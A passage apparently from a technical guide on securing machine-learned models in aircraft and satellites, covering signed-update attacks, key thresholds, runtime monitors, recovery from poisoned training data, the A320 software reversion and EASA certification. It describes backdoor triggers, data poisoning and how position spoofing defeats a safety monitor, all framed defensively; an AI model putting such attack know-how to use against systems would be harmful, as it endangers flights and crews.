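An attacker can cause harm with files that the company signed. Suppose version 7 of the ship detector misses ships painted in a certain pattern, and version 8 fixes this. An attacker who saved a copy of version 7 can send it to the satellite again with its valid signature.

This is a rollback attack, one of several described in *Security*, The Update Framework's guide to attacks on software updates. The table shows how the main ones apply to the detector.

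| Attack | What the attacker does | Why a simple signature check fails | What the satellite should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Sends version 7 after version 8 | The company signed version 7 | The version number never goes down |
| Freeze | Hides version 8 and keeps presenting version 7 as the latest | Version 7 is still genuine | The signed statement of what is latest has not expired |
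| Mix-and-match | Combines version 8 weights with version 7 preprocessing | The company signed both files | One signed list names all the versions that belong together |
| Wrong software | Sends a model made for another satellite's camera | The company signed that model too | The file is the one this satellite needs |
| Key theft | Signs a harmful model with a stolen key | The signature is mathematically correct | Enough different keys have signed |

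Attackers can also exploit the version number that the satellite uses to reject old updates. If the satellite stores the number in 16 bits, the highest possible value is 65,535. An attacker who gets the satellite to accept that number once can block all later updates, because the satellite will treat them as old. To recover from this fast-forward attack, the company needs a secure way to reset the number.

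### Separate roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design that addresses these attacks together. Work on it began in late 2009, after two of its developers found security flaws in all the popular systems for installing Linux software. TUF divides the authority to approve an update among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with its keys |
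|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the satellite trusts for each role | Take over all later updates |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the update files | Approve a harmful file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each list of files | Offer mismatched versions, with the timestamp key as well |
| Timestamp | A short, frequently renewed statement identifying the latest snapshot | Hide new updates |

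The company can keep the timestamp key on a connected computer that uses it to sign automatically. This makes the key easier to steal, but a thief could do little with it alone. The root keys are the most valuable, and the framework's specification says owners should keep them offline.

When an update arrives, the satellite first checks for changes to its list of trusted keys. It then checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order, rejecting any that has too few valid signatures, has a lower version number than before or has expired. If all three pass, it accepts the model file up to the size stated in the targets list, then checks its hash. The size limit prevents an attacker from filling the satellite's memory with endless data.

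The company can also limit which files a supplier can sign. It might let the camera manufacturer sign only files in the "camera" folder. A thief with the manufacturer's key could then damage the camera software but not replace the ship detector.

The framework can't stop someone who controls the connection from blocking an update, but the expiry date lets the satellite detect that its information is out of date. The operator then has to decide whether the satellite should keep using the old model.

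### When a thief has one of three keys

Suppose a machine-learning engineer holds key A for the targets role, a safety reviewer holds key B and an operations manager holds key C. The satellite accepts a new targets list only if at least two of the three people have signed it with their keys.

Suppose a satellite accepts a list of models only if the company has signed it with at least two of its three keys, A, B and C. If an attacker steals key A and signs a list that contains a harmful model, the satellite finds only one valid signature and rejects the list. Adding A's signature twice does not help, because each key counts only once. The company can still release updates with B and C.

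Once the company discovers the theft, it creates key D for the engineer. The holders of the root keys sign a new list that trusts B, C and D for the targets role. After the satellite accepts this list, signatures made with A no longer count. Until then, the attacker needs only one more key, so the company should send the new list quickly.

The procedure is stricter if the thief has taken a root key. Suppose there are also three root keys, R1, R2 and R3, two of which must sign, and the company wants to replace the stolen R1 with R4. The new list needs two signatures from the old set and two from the new set. R2 and R3 belong to both sets, so their signatures are enough, but a thief with only R1 can't appoint new keys.

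If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, a system with one key has a 1% chance of compromise. With two of three, the chance is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The same calculation applies to accidental loss. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost, there is a 0.03% chance that the company will lose two and be unable to sign. Requiring all three signatures would make theft harder still, but the company would then have about a 3% chance of losing a key and being unable to sign any updates.

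These figures are too optimistic if all three people keep their keys on similar laptops that the same malware could infect. The two-of-three rule also wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attack if the signers had all trusted the same build computer, because each would have approved the malicious file in good faith. The safety reviewer adds more protection by testing the model on a separate computer before signing.

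### Loading software onto an aircraft

Airlines install much of an aircraft's software as loadable parts, which are sets of files with their own part numbers. Among the ARINC standards shared by airlines and equipment makers, ARINC 665 defines the format of these parts, ARINC 615A defines a method of loading them over a network, and ARINC 835 gives guidance on signing them. Airlines could install a machine-learned model for an onboard detector in the same way.

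For example, a manufacturer might sign a new traffic detector and send it to the airline's server. A technician copies it to a maintenance laptop, connects the laptop to the parked aircraft and starts the transfer. Afterwards, the technician compares the part number on the cockpit display with the one on the work order.

The location of the last signature check matters most. If only the server checks the signature, malware on the laptop can alter the model afterwards, but the aircraft's own equipment can reject the altered file if it also checks. The technician's comparison does not reveal tampering, because an altered part can display the correct number.

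Older equipment may check a file only for transmission errors, using a checksum. A very simple checksum might add the values in a file, so a file with the values 10, 20 and 30 would have the same checksum, 60, as an altered file with 11, 19 and 30. Real checksums are better at catching accidental errors, but they use no secret key, so an attacker can calculate a new one for the altered file. An airline with such equipment has to protect the laptop and the loading port with measures such as locked storage and a dedicated laptop that never connects to the internet.

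RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation equipment standards, publish guidance on airlines' practical duties in DO-355 and its European equivalent, ED-204. These duties include how airlines handle airborne software, ground support equipment and digital certificates.

Rollback protection also needs some flexibility on an aircraft. An airline may have a good reason to reinstall an older model version, such as a fault in the new one. If the equipment rejected every lower version number, the manufacturer would have to reissue the old model under a new number. If it accepted every signed version, a technician could install one with a known flaw. A signed list of the versions approved for that aircraft can allow justified rollbacks while blocking versions with known flaws.

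Electronic flight bags use a different update channel, as the airline usually updates these tablets over the internet through its device-management system. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) includes flight bags among the assets that an attacker might target. It also warns that an aircraft's networks are not completely separate, because critical systems sometimes share gateways with the passenger networks. An airline should therefore not assume that a harmful update to a flight bag can affect only the tablet.

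If a flight bag's AI assistant runs on a supplier's server, the airline may have no model file to check. The supplier can replace the model without changing any file on the tablet. The airline can contractually require notice of model changes and regularly repeat a fixed set of test questions, but neither gives as much assurance as checking the model file.

### Sending a model to a satellite

A satellite's uplink needs protection against forged and repeated commands. Shigol and colleagues describe a replay attack as resending captured commands or telemetry to trigger unauthorised actions. The control centre can prevent this by giving each command a number and an authentication code, which it calculates from the number, the command and a secret key. If the satellite has already accepted command 5,300, it will reject a recording of command 5,012, and an attacker cannot change the recording's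 number without invalidating the code.

The satellite must remember the last sequence number after a restart, or an attacker could replay every old command. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on standards, defines this kind of protection in its Space Data Link Security Protocol, CCSDS 355.0-B.

Uplink authentication shows that a message came from someone with the control centre's secret key, but not that the release team approved the model inside it. An intruder in the operations network, like the one who attacked KA-SAT, could send a harmful model over the authenticated link. The satellite should therefore check the model's signature itself, using keys that the control centre does not hold.

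Short contacts make the transfer slow. The detector's 5 million weights take up 20 megabytes, or 160 million bits. At 64,000 bits per second, sending them takes about 42 minutes, so the transfer needs five ten-minute passes. With one byte per weight, the file shrinks to 5 megabytes and needs two passes.

When a model upload takes more than one pass, the satellite has to store the incomplete model between passes without using it. The CCSDS File Delivery Protocol (CCSDS 727.0-B) lets the satellite request missing pieces, so the control centre does not have to restart the transfer. But the satellite cannot use a hash of the whole file to detect tampering until every piece has arrived.

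To find errors sooner, the company can divide the 20-megabyte file into 20 pieces and first send a signed manifest containing the hash of each piece. The hashes total 640 bytes. If a piece arrives damaged, the satellite can detect this at once, and resending that piece takes about two minutes instead of 42 for the whole file. The satellite should still check the complete model before using it, while keeping the old one in a separate part of its memory.

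Sending only the changed weights would save time, but the satellite could end up with a mixture of two models if it applied them to the wrong version. The signature should therefore cover both the changes and the complete resulting model.

The satellite checks expiry dates against its own clock. If a fault sets the clock back ten years, old statements will look valid again. If a fault sets it forward ten years, the satellite may reject every new update, including one meant to correct the fault. Operators need an authenticated way to set the clock that does not depend on those expiry dates.

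Satellite operators also need a way to detect a freeze attack. Most satellites wait for operators to send updates rather than checking for them. An intruder at a ground station could discard a new model and report that the transfer had succeeded. Operators can check for this by having the satellite report the hash of its current model in authenticated telemetry.

### Keys that last for years

A satellite launched in 2026 might still be working in 2041. During that time, staff will leave, companies may merge and someone may steal a key. The operator can prepare by installing several public root keys before launch and storing the matching private keys in different places. If the satellite trusts version 3 of the key list and the operator has reached version 9, the operator can send the six missing versions in order. The satellite accepts each version only if it carries enough signatures from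 the keys in the previous one.

The specification for The Update Framework warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible if a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold. It advises owners to replace the keys by a route outside the normal update system. An airline can do this by opening the avionics box and installing new keys by hand. A satellite operator usually has only the radio link, so the choice of root keys before launch matters much more.

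A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and the other two signature types in the framework's reference software. A long-lived satellite therefore needs either signatures designed to resist quantum computers or enough spare memory and processing power to adopt them later.

### The OPS-SAT demonstration

In 2023, a team from the European technology group Thales showed the risk of a satellite accepting software that looks harmless. The target was OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which ESA let outside teams test software too risky for ordinary missions.

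ESA reports that the team uploaded software that looked harmless but contained a weakness, which the team later used to reach the satellite's control layer, normally off limits to experimenters. The team then replaced a camera image and turned the satellite away from its normal direction. Thales adds that its four researchers could hide selected areas in images and conceal their activity.

The team had far more help than an outside attacker would. It was allowed to run software on the satellite, knew how the satellite worked and tested the attack on an identical copy on the ground. ESA says none of its other satellites let outside teams run software on board. Thales wrote in its headline that it "seized control" of the satellite, but both organisations report that ESA could regain control at any time.

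The demonstration is therefore evidence mainly about the risk from approved software, and only weak evidence that a stranger could break into a satellite by radio. A signature would not have stopped the attack, because it would only have confirmed that the uploaded program was the one ESA had accepted. A satellite that runs AI applications from several companies needs strong barriers between those applications and the systems that control its camera and direction.

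The attack affected only the satellite's working memory, which ESA completely reset afterwards. If the team had also altered the stored software, a reset alone might not have removed those changes.

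## Fallback in operation and restoration from a trusted state

Operators who suspect an attack first have to keep the aircraft or spacecraft safe, sometimes within seconds. Returning the system to a trusted state is a separate task that can take weeks. A pilot who switches off a malfunctioning traffic detector protects that flight, but the altered model is still in the avionics box and will run again on the next flight.

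### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model while the model is running and starts a fallback if something looks wrong. Shigol and colleagues recommend runtime monitoring for satellites, along with adversarial training and more resilient data handling.

Some monitors check the model's inputs. A runway detector's monitor might reject images darker than any in the test set, because they lie outside the operating domain, the conditions under which engineers have shown that the model works. Other monitors check the outputs. If the detected runway jumps 50 metres sideways between two images, the detector has made a mistake, regardless of what the images show. Neither check would catch a backdoor that makes the model give a plausible but wrong answer for an ordinary-looking image.

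Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks will raise one about every 28 hours. Designers can require three alarms in a row before the fallback starts, which removes most random errors but not sun glare that lasts for several images. This requirement also delays the fallback by a fifth of a second.

### A simpler controller that takes over

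A monitor can also ignore the model's answers and watch the vehicle instead. Suppose a learned controller flies a cargo drone that must not cross an airport's boundary. The drone also carries a much simpler controller that can only brake and hover, which engineers can test thoroughly or even verify mathematically. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while there is still room to stop:

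d = v² / (2a) + v × t

Here d is the distance needed, v is the drone's speed, a is its braking rate and t is the delay before braking starts. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared and a one-second delay, the drone needs 50 + 20 = 70 metres. If the monitor switches at that distance, the drone stops in time even if someone has poisoned the learned controller.

This protection depends on an accurate position for the drone. If a spoofer shifts the drone's satellite position by 100 metres, away from the airport, the monitor calculates a distance of 170 metres when the drone is really 70 metres from the boundary, and does nothing. It switches to the simple controller only when the drone is 30 metres inside the airport, and if that controller uses the same receiver, the drone may also hover in the wrong place. The monitor therefore needs a position source that the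 same false signal can't affect, such as an inertial unit that never uses satellite fixes to correct its position.

An attacker can also trigger the fallback on purpose. By shifting the drone's reported position towards the boundary, they can make it stop wherever they like, perhaps above a field where an accomplice is waiting to steal its cargo.

The handover between controllers can also be dangerous. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising near Tampa pitched down without a command from its crew. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators BEA, reports that this lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to the notice, the movement probably occurred during a switch between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. AeroInside's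 *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. BEA's notice leaves open whether the switch caused the movement or one fault caused both. Either way, designers should test the handover, including whether the backup starts from the current position of the control surfaces.

### Crew takeover

A crew can take over from a faulty model if they know that something is wrong, have time to act and have information the attacker has not changed. That time can be very short. An airliner on a normal three-degree approach at 130 knots descends about 11 feet per second, so at a height of 200 feet it is about 17 seconds from the ground. If the pilots take five seconds to understand a warning and react, the aircraft descends nearly 60 feet in that time.

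A spoofed satellite position may also shift the aircraft on the cockpit map. The instruments would then agree with the model, giving the pilots less reason to take over. A remote pilot depends on a data link, which the attacker could jam at the same time, so the aircraft still needs an automatic fallback for when the link fails.

An airline that distrusts its engine-maintenance model can return to inspections at fixed intervals. This works only if the airline still has enough mechanics, hangar space and spare parts for the extra inspections. An airline that has cut all three because the model worked well may have to ground aircraft instead.

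### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft in safe mode typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off its instruments, keeps its radio receiver on and waits for commands. It uses a simple program and as few sensors as possible, so it can often survive for days without help. This program should not include any learned model.

Safe mode is a poor fallback during a landing or an engine burn to enter orbit, because the spacecraft can't pause and try again later. Even in an ordinary orbit, a satellite in safe mode may be unable to avoid a collision. An attacker who can trigger safe mode repeatedly, for example with the poisoned telemetry forecasts described earlier, can stop the mission without damaging anything.

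Safe mode also relies on commands coming from the rightful operators. If an intruder controls the operations network, a satellite waiting in safe mode may receive its commands from the intruder. Operators can prepare for this with a second control centre that has its own login system and keys.

Many models need a less drastic fallback. If operators distrust an onboard cloud filter, they can order the satellite to stop deleting images and store them until someone on the ground has checked a sample. The satellite will collect fewer new images once its memory is full, but it will not lose any it has already taken.

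### What a trusted state includes

A trusted state is a recorded combination of software, model, data and configuration that the team knows to be sound and can restore. If the team restores only the model's weights, malicious changes can remain in the software, data or configuration.

| Part | What can happen if the team leaves it unchanged | What the team should check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A backdoor remains | The hash matches a release from before the attack |
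| Training data | The next retraining brings the backdoor back | The data matches a dated copy, and someone has reviewed later records |
| Preprocessing code | A sound model receives distorted inputs | The version is the one used in the model's tests |
| Configuration | The labels "ship" and "no ship" stay swapped | Every setting matches the signed manifest |
| Keys | The intruder signs another harmful release | The new keys have never been on a compromised computer |
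| Hardware | Altered software inside a chip changes the files again | The team has replaced the part, or restarted it from memory nobody can alter |

The team has to shut the intruder out before restoring anything. If a stolen administrator account still works after the team restores the training data, the intruder can poison the data again.

Replacing a satellite's stolen command key takes particular care because the satellite and the control centre share the same secret. If the operators encrypt a new key with the stolen one and send it by radio, the thief can decrypt it. The operators can avoid this by storing several spare keys on the satellite before launch, along with a master key that they use only to switch between them. They should keep their own copies of all these keys offline.

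### Recovery images and secure boot

A recovery image is a minimal, tested copy of a computer's software, stored in memory that the normal software can't change. Secure boot is a series of signature checks that the computer makes as it starts. Permanent code in the processor checks the boot loader, a small program that loads everything else. The boot loader checks the operating system, which checks the application and the model. If any check fails, the computer can start from the recovery image instead.

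Neither secure boot nor a watchdog timer detects a poisoned model that the company signed. A watchdog timer is a circuit that restarts a computer when its software stops sending a regular signal, and a poisoned ship detector can send that signal on time while it misses ships. The operators therefore have to order the recovery themselves.

Recovery images also become outdated: by 2036, one written before a 2026 launch would contain software flaws discovered over the previous ten years. It might also contain the original list of trusted keys, so a key stolen and revoked in 2030 would work again after recovery. Operators can reduce both problems by limiting the image to a few tasks, such as receiving commands, controlling power and loading new software. They should store the current key list in separate memory that recovery does not reset.

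### Offline backups and restoration tests

A backup system that copies files automatically will also copy poisoned ones, often within minutes. An intruder with an administrator account may be able to delete the backups too. An offline backup on a disconnected drive or tape avoids this, preferably kept by someone who does not administer the training cluster. It should include everything in the trusted state except the private keys, which need their own protected copies.

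A team can't rely on a backup until they have restored a system from it. In a restoration test, engineers rebuild the model on computers disconnected from the normal network, compare every hash and run a fixed set of images whose correct outputs they recorded earlier. They should also retrain the model, because the weights can work even if the training data is unusable. The data may be in a format the training program can't read, which is one of the risks Weber and Franke list. A test can also reveal simpler failures, such as a backup whose only decryption key is on the server it should replace.

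The engineers should time each stage. If copying the data takes two hours but finding someone authorised to open the safe takes two days, faster drives will barely shorten the restoration.

### How many old versions to keep

Suppose a company retrains its ship detector on the first of each month and keeps the current version and three predecessors. An attacker poisons the training data on 10 March, and the company finds out on 20 July.

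| Trained on | Version | Status on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 23 | Clean, but already deleted |
| 1 April | 24 | Suspect |
| 1 May | 25 | Suspect |
| 1 June | 26 | Suspect |
| 1 July | 27 | Suspect, and in use |

The company has four saved versions, and none of them is clean. One more would have been enough, but only because of when the attack began. The attack went unnoticed for 132 days. If an equally long attack had begun on 31 March, the company would have found it on 10 August, after five retrainings, and would have needed six saved versions to have a clean one.

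To be sure of having a clean version, the company must keep each one for at least:

retention time = longest time to detection + time between retrainings

The second term is needed because the last clean version may be almost a month old when the poisoning starts. With a detection time of 132 days and months of up to 31 days, the result is 163 days.

Nobody knows the longest detection time in advance. The SolarWinds intrusion went unnoticed for about 14 months, counting from the first test code. A company planning for a delay that long would need to keep about 16 monthly versions. At 20 megabytes each, the weights would take up only 320 megabytes, so there is little reason to delete any. The training images take far more space, but the company can store one full copy and then only each month's changes.

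The company also has to work out when the poisoning began. If hashes or provenance records don't show this and the team knows the trigger, it can test old versions of the model for the backdoor. With 16 versions in order, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about four tests. But a version trained on only the first few poisoned images may pass the test and still be unsafe to build on, so the team should go back at least one version before the latest one that passes.

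After restoring version 23, the company should retrain from it, using data from before 10 March and any later images it has reviewed. If each month's training starts from the previous month's weights, cleaning the data and continuing from version 27 could leave part of the backdoor in place.

### Old weights under a new version number

The satellite would reject version 23 because it is running version 27 and doesn't accept lower version numbers. This check prevents an attacker from sending it an old model. If the operators turned the check off, even briefly, an attacker could install any old version with a valid signature.

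The company can leave the check on and release the March weights as version 28. It packages them with the March preprocessing code, documents their origin in a new version record, repeats its tests and signs the new manifest. The satellite accepts version 28 because it is higher than 27, and will then reject versions 24 to 27 if an attacker sends them again. The weights have not changed, so anyone can check them against the hash recorded in March.

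Before signing, the team needs to find out why it replaced version 23. If April's version was a routine update, the old weights may be only slightly less accurate. If it fixed a tendency to miss ships when the Sun is low, version 28 will bring that fault back. The company could then stop using the detector on low-sun images until it has trained a clean replacement.

### The A320 software reversion

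In late 2025, airlines returned a large part of the world's A320 fleet to older software within days. The rollback followed the JetBlue incident and involved neither an attack nor a learned model.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the A320's flight controls. Its alert to operators, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running the L104 software standard. Airbus told operators to return affected aircraft to the previous standard, L103+, before their next flight.

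The cause is less certain than the alert suggests. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar data centre SIDC, gives a bit flip caused by a high-energy particle as the most likely trigger. The American investigation was still open in May 2026. That month, in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software safety engineer Daniels (2026) guessed that L104 had added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that it lacked enough protection in software.

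One such protection, which Daniels used on the Airbus A380's landing gear, keeps three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed. If radiation changes one copy, the program restores it from the others. This would not stop an attacker who can write to the memory, because they could change all three copies to match.

Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work. Mechanics may have changed far fewer than 5,900 aircraft. Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* (2025) reports that several airlines lowered their estimates of how many of their jets were affected. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that about 550 might need a change.

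Airbus expected the work to take three hours per aircraft. A mechanic first identified the software in both ELACs, then loaded L103+ into one computer while the other's circuit breaker was open. After checking the part number, the mechanic did the same for the other computer. Even if all 6,000 aircraft had needed this, it would have taken 18,000 hours in total, which hundreds of operators could share.

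Equipment caused some of the delays. Mechanics load the software by cable from a device they carry into the cockpit, as a precaution against cyberattacks, and at least one major airline did not have enough of these devices. Some older aircraft needed new computers. The first estimate was 1,000, which industry sources later said was too high.

Airlines also had to find out which aircraft were affected. Daily Sabah reports that the alert gave no serial numbers and that Airbus does not have a complete, real-time view of which software each aircraft uses. Airbus' *Ensuring a Correct Aircraft Technical Configuration* describes a wider problem, with more than 30 cases in two years in which an aircraft flew with a computer standard it was not authorised to have. Typically, a mechanic had fitted a spare computer with the right hardware number but the wrong software already installed. After an attack,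 fitting a spare that still contains a poisoned model could reintroduce it in the same way.

Regulators named specific part numbers, which prevented the faulty version from returning. EASA required L103+ and prohibited airlines from putting L104 back on the affected aircraft. In July 2026, it also allowed later standards without the fault.

The A320 case shows that a fleet can return to older software in about three days if a sound version exists and the owners can reach every vehicle. Recovery from an attack would probably take longer. Airbus could tell airlines that all earlier standards for this type of ELAC were unaffected, but a company with poisoned data would first have to work out which versions are clean and check the loading devices for tampering. The three days don't include the 29 days between the JetBlue incident and the alert, when aircraft were still flying with L104.

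Nobody seems to have published comparable timings for restoring a learned model on an aircraft or satellite. The Collins Aerospace ransomware attack is a rough guide to recovery on the ground. Berlin airport was still struggling to restore its systems five days after the attack.

### Restoring a model in orbit

A satellite operator can't send a mechanic to reload a model by cable. By the earlier estimate, the ship detector's 20-megabyte model takes five ten-minute passes to upload. A company with 50 satellites would need 250 passes, or about 42 hours of continuous antenna time at one ground station. The work would actually take longer, because there are gaps between passes.

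Recovery is much faster if the clean weights are already on board. The company then only has to send the signed manifest for version 28, which identifies the stored weights by their hash. A one-kilobyte manifest takes about an eighth of a second at 64,000 bits per second, so each satellite needs only one pass.

But a satellite that stores only its current and previous models would have versions 27 and 26 on 20 July, and both are suspect. The company could reserve space for a third, deliberately old model. If it uploads a six-month-old version every January and July, the stored model is always between six and twelve months old. On 20 July, the stored model would be the January version, which predates the attack. It would probably be less accurate than the March version, but the satellite could use it during the five passes needed to upload the March weights.

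## Whether safety certification covers an attacker

Airlines could put older software back on the A320 within days partly because regulators had already approved it. In certification, an aviation regulator such as EASA or the FAA examines evidence that a design meets its safety requirements and then approves it. Engineers developed this process mainly to deal with faults, design mistakes and wear, so a certified model is not necessarily protected against someone trying to make it fail.

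### The case for relying on certification

Suppose a manufacturer has certified a camera-based detector that warns pilots of other aircraft. It might argue that the detector is also secure enough, for four reasons:

1. In tests, the detector gave a wrong answer in only one frame (a single camera image) per million.
2. The test frames represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.
3. An attacker cannot produce materially different conditions.
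4. The model on the aircraft is the one the regulator certified.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the low error rate is the weakest support for security even when it is accurate.

### What one error in a million means

A test can only estimate an error rate. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent frames would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3 million frames. The manufacturer therefore needs about 3 million error-free frames to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a million. At ten frames per second, that is 83 hours of video. The manufacturer needs much more than this, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and so not independent.

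The result is an average over frames that occur by chance. Suppose the detector has a backdoor and misses any aircraft with a yellow square on its wing. Its overall error rate is:

R = q × e₁ + (1 − q) × e₀

Here q is the share of frames that contain a yellow square, e₁ is the error rate on those frames and e₀ is the error rate on all others. Suppose yellow squares appear by chance in one frame in a billion, so q = 10⁻⁹, and that e₁ = 1 and e₀ = 10⁻⁶. Then R is about 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. The backdoor raises the error rate by only a tenth of a percent, and 3 million random frames have about a 0.3% chance of including a yellow square. But if an attacker paints the square on an aircraft, q becomes 1 whenever that aircraft is in view, and the detector misses it every time.

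Attackers can also exploit a model that has no backdoor. Someone with a captured avionics box could play recorded frames to it at ten per second and expect to find an error after about 28 hours. They would still have to recreate the scene from that frame outdoors, which might be impossible. Searching for errors on a copy of the model would be more useful, because they could limit the search to patterns they can print.

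Some evidence does cover inputs an attacker selects. The simple detector from the section on sensors adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01, and reports an aircraft if the total is above zero. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the total can fall by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 100ε. If an image has a total of 2, the detector will therefore still report an aircraft after any change smaller than 0.02 per pixel. Engineers can calculate similar limits for neural networks, but this is much harder for large ones. The guarantee applies only to the images they checked, and it does not cover a bright patch that changes a few pixels by more than ε.

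### Learning assurance and the operating domain

Conventional certification relies on tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement, which is impossible for learned weights. EASA's answer is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main challenge is guaranteeing that a model trained on sampled data will perform adequately on unseen operational data.

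The applicant first defines the operating domain, such as the distances, light levels and weather in which the detector must work. It then collects data that covers this domain and keeps the test data separate from the training data. After training, it tests the model, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again.

EASA wants applicants to show that the operating domain has no untested gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells, called hypercubes, and checking how much data falls in each. Ten conditions, each split into ten ranges, produce 10 billion cells. Three million frames could reach at most 0.03% of them. Applicants can reduce the number of cells by using wider ranges or ruling out impossible combinations, but the paper still calls proof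 of completeness a significant engineering hurdle.

Even complete coverage would leave out anything nobody thought to list. A frame with a yellow square may have ordinary light, distance and weather, so it belongs to a cell the manufacturer has already tested. Tests that represent normal flying very well may still contain no example of the attack.

### Conditions an attacker can repeat

The claim that an attacker cannot produce materially different conditions could mean either that the attacker cannot create a scene outside the operating domain or that they cannot make a rare scene common.

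For example, the Sun might dazzle a landing camera on one approach in 100,000. The manufacturer's tests include such glare, and the detector often fails in it, but the glare is so rare that these failures hardly affect the average error rate. Someone with a mirror beside the runway could produce similar glare on every approach. That glare would still be within the operating domain, but the average error rate would no longer describe the risk at that runway.

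Physical limits rule out some attacks. A detailed pattern on a Cessna's wings would blur at 2 miles, and an outsider cannot easily change the readings from a sensor inside an engine. The manufacturer can use such limits in its argument, but it has to demonstrate them for each attack route in its threat model.

### A certified model that is already poisoned

The manufacturer can use signatures and part numbers to support its claim that the aircraft carries the certified model, but mistakes still happen, such as the unauthorised computer standards that Airbus found.

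Showing that an aircraft carries an exact copy of the certified model does not rule out poisoning or extraction. If someone poisoned the training data before certification, the regulator approved the poisoned model, and every aircraft with an exact copy has the backdoor. A customer can also extract a certified model as easily as an uncertified one.

### Assessing safety and security together

A defender of certification would reply that every regulator considers more than a detector's error rate before approving it. The applicant must also assess what happens when the detector fails, whether another sensor or the pilot can compensate, and how someone might interfere with it. The manufacturer and the airline must manage security within their own organisations.

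In the European guidance, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), the safety team identifies hazards and sets a target for how likely a successful attack may be. The security team then reports how likely a successful attack is with existing controls, along with any new threats or hazards it has found. The two teams repeat this until the risk is acceptable.

In the engine-maintenance example, the airline might add the second mechanic's signature at this stage because the existing controls did not meet the safety team's target.

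Certification as a whole does not ignore attackers, but a low error rate does not establish security. The protection against attackers comes from the security assessment, which is only as good as its estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, and nobody has reliable figures for attacks on machine learning systems.

The safety team also has to tell the security team which of its calculations assume independent errors. For example, three wrong frames in a row may be extremely unlikely by chance, but a pattern that stays in view can cause all three.

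### What EASA asks applicants to do about attacks

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, its 2024 guidance on Level 1 and 2 machine learning, has three objectives on information security. Under IS-01, the applicant should identify "information security risks with an impact on safety", including threats specific to AI. EASA names evasion, poisoning and the "oracle" attacks described earlier. The applicant should also document a plan to deal with those risks (IS-02) and verify that the controls work (IS-03).

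These objectives address much of the gap that a random test leaves. EASA wants this verification to combine analysis, reviews and "security-oriented robustness testing". It also links evasion to its learning-assurance objectives, which cover tests on adversarial cases. A manufacturer that followed the guidance could not rely on its one-in-a-million figure alone.

EASA's suggested method for detecting poisoning is less convincing. Its example is STRIP, which blends an image with many others and measures how much the model's answers vary. If 100 blends of a normal image give 60 answers of "aircraft" and 40 of "no aircraft", their entropy (a measure of variety) is 0.97 bits. If the image contains a backdoor trigger, the trigger may force the same answer in all 100 blends, for an entropy of 0. But STRIP checks individual images for a trigger, and the manufacturer usually has no image with the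 trigger before the model enters service, so it could run STRIP on its whole test set and find nothing.

### Which of EASA's documents are binding

The concept paper is not law, and EASA writes that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still apply parts of it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records what EASA expects of that applicant. A manufacturer seeking approval could therefore have to meet these objectives before they become general rules.

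| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules, not yet binding |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance, with comments due by 12 August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Not among the AI documents EASA listed in September 2026 |

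NPA 2025-07 would turn much of this work into aviation rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, has four parts. EASA first proposes a general framework, then develops acceptable means of compliance (methods it will accept as meeting a rule) and guidance. The remaining parts adapt the rules for each area of aviation, such as aircraft design, maintenance and air traffic services.

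Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA did not list a second proposal in the paper it presented in September, and it is unclear whether it published one later that year. Until the adaptations are in force, maintenance companies and aircraft designers will share a set of proposed principles but have no final AI rules for their own work.

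Proposed Issue 03 extends EASA's technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. With reinforcement learning, an attacker can teach a controller the wrong behaviour by altering the reward signal during training, without changing any labelled data.

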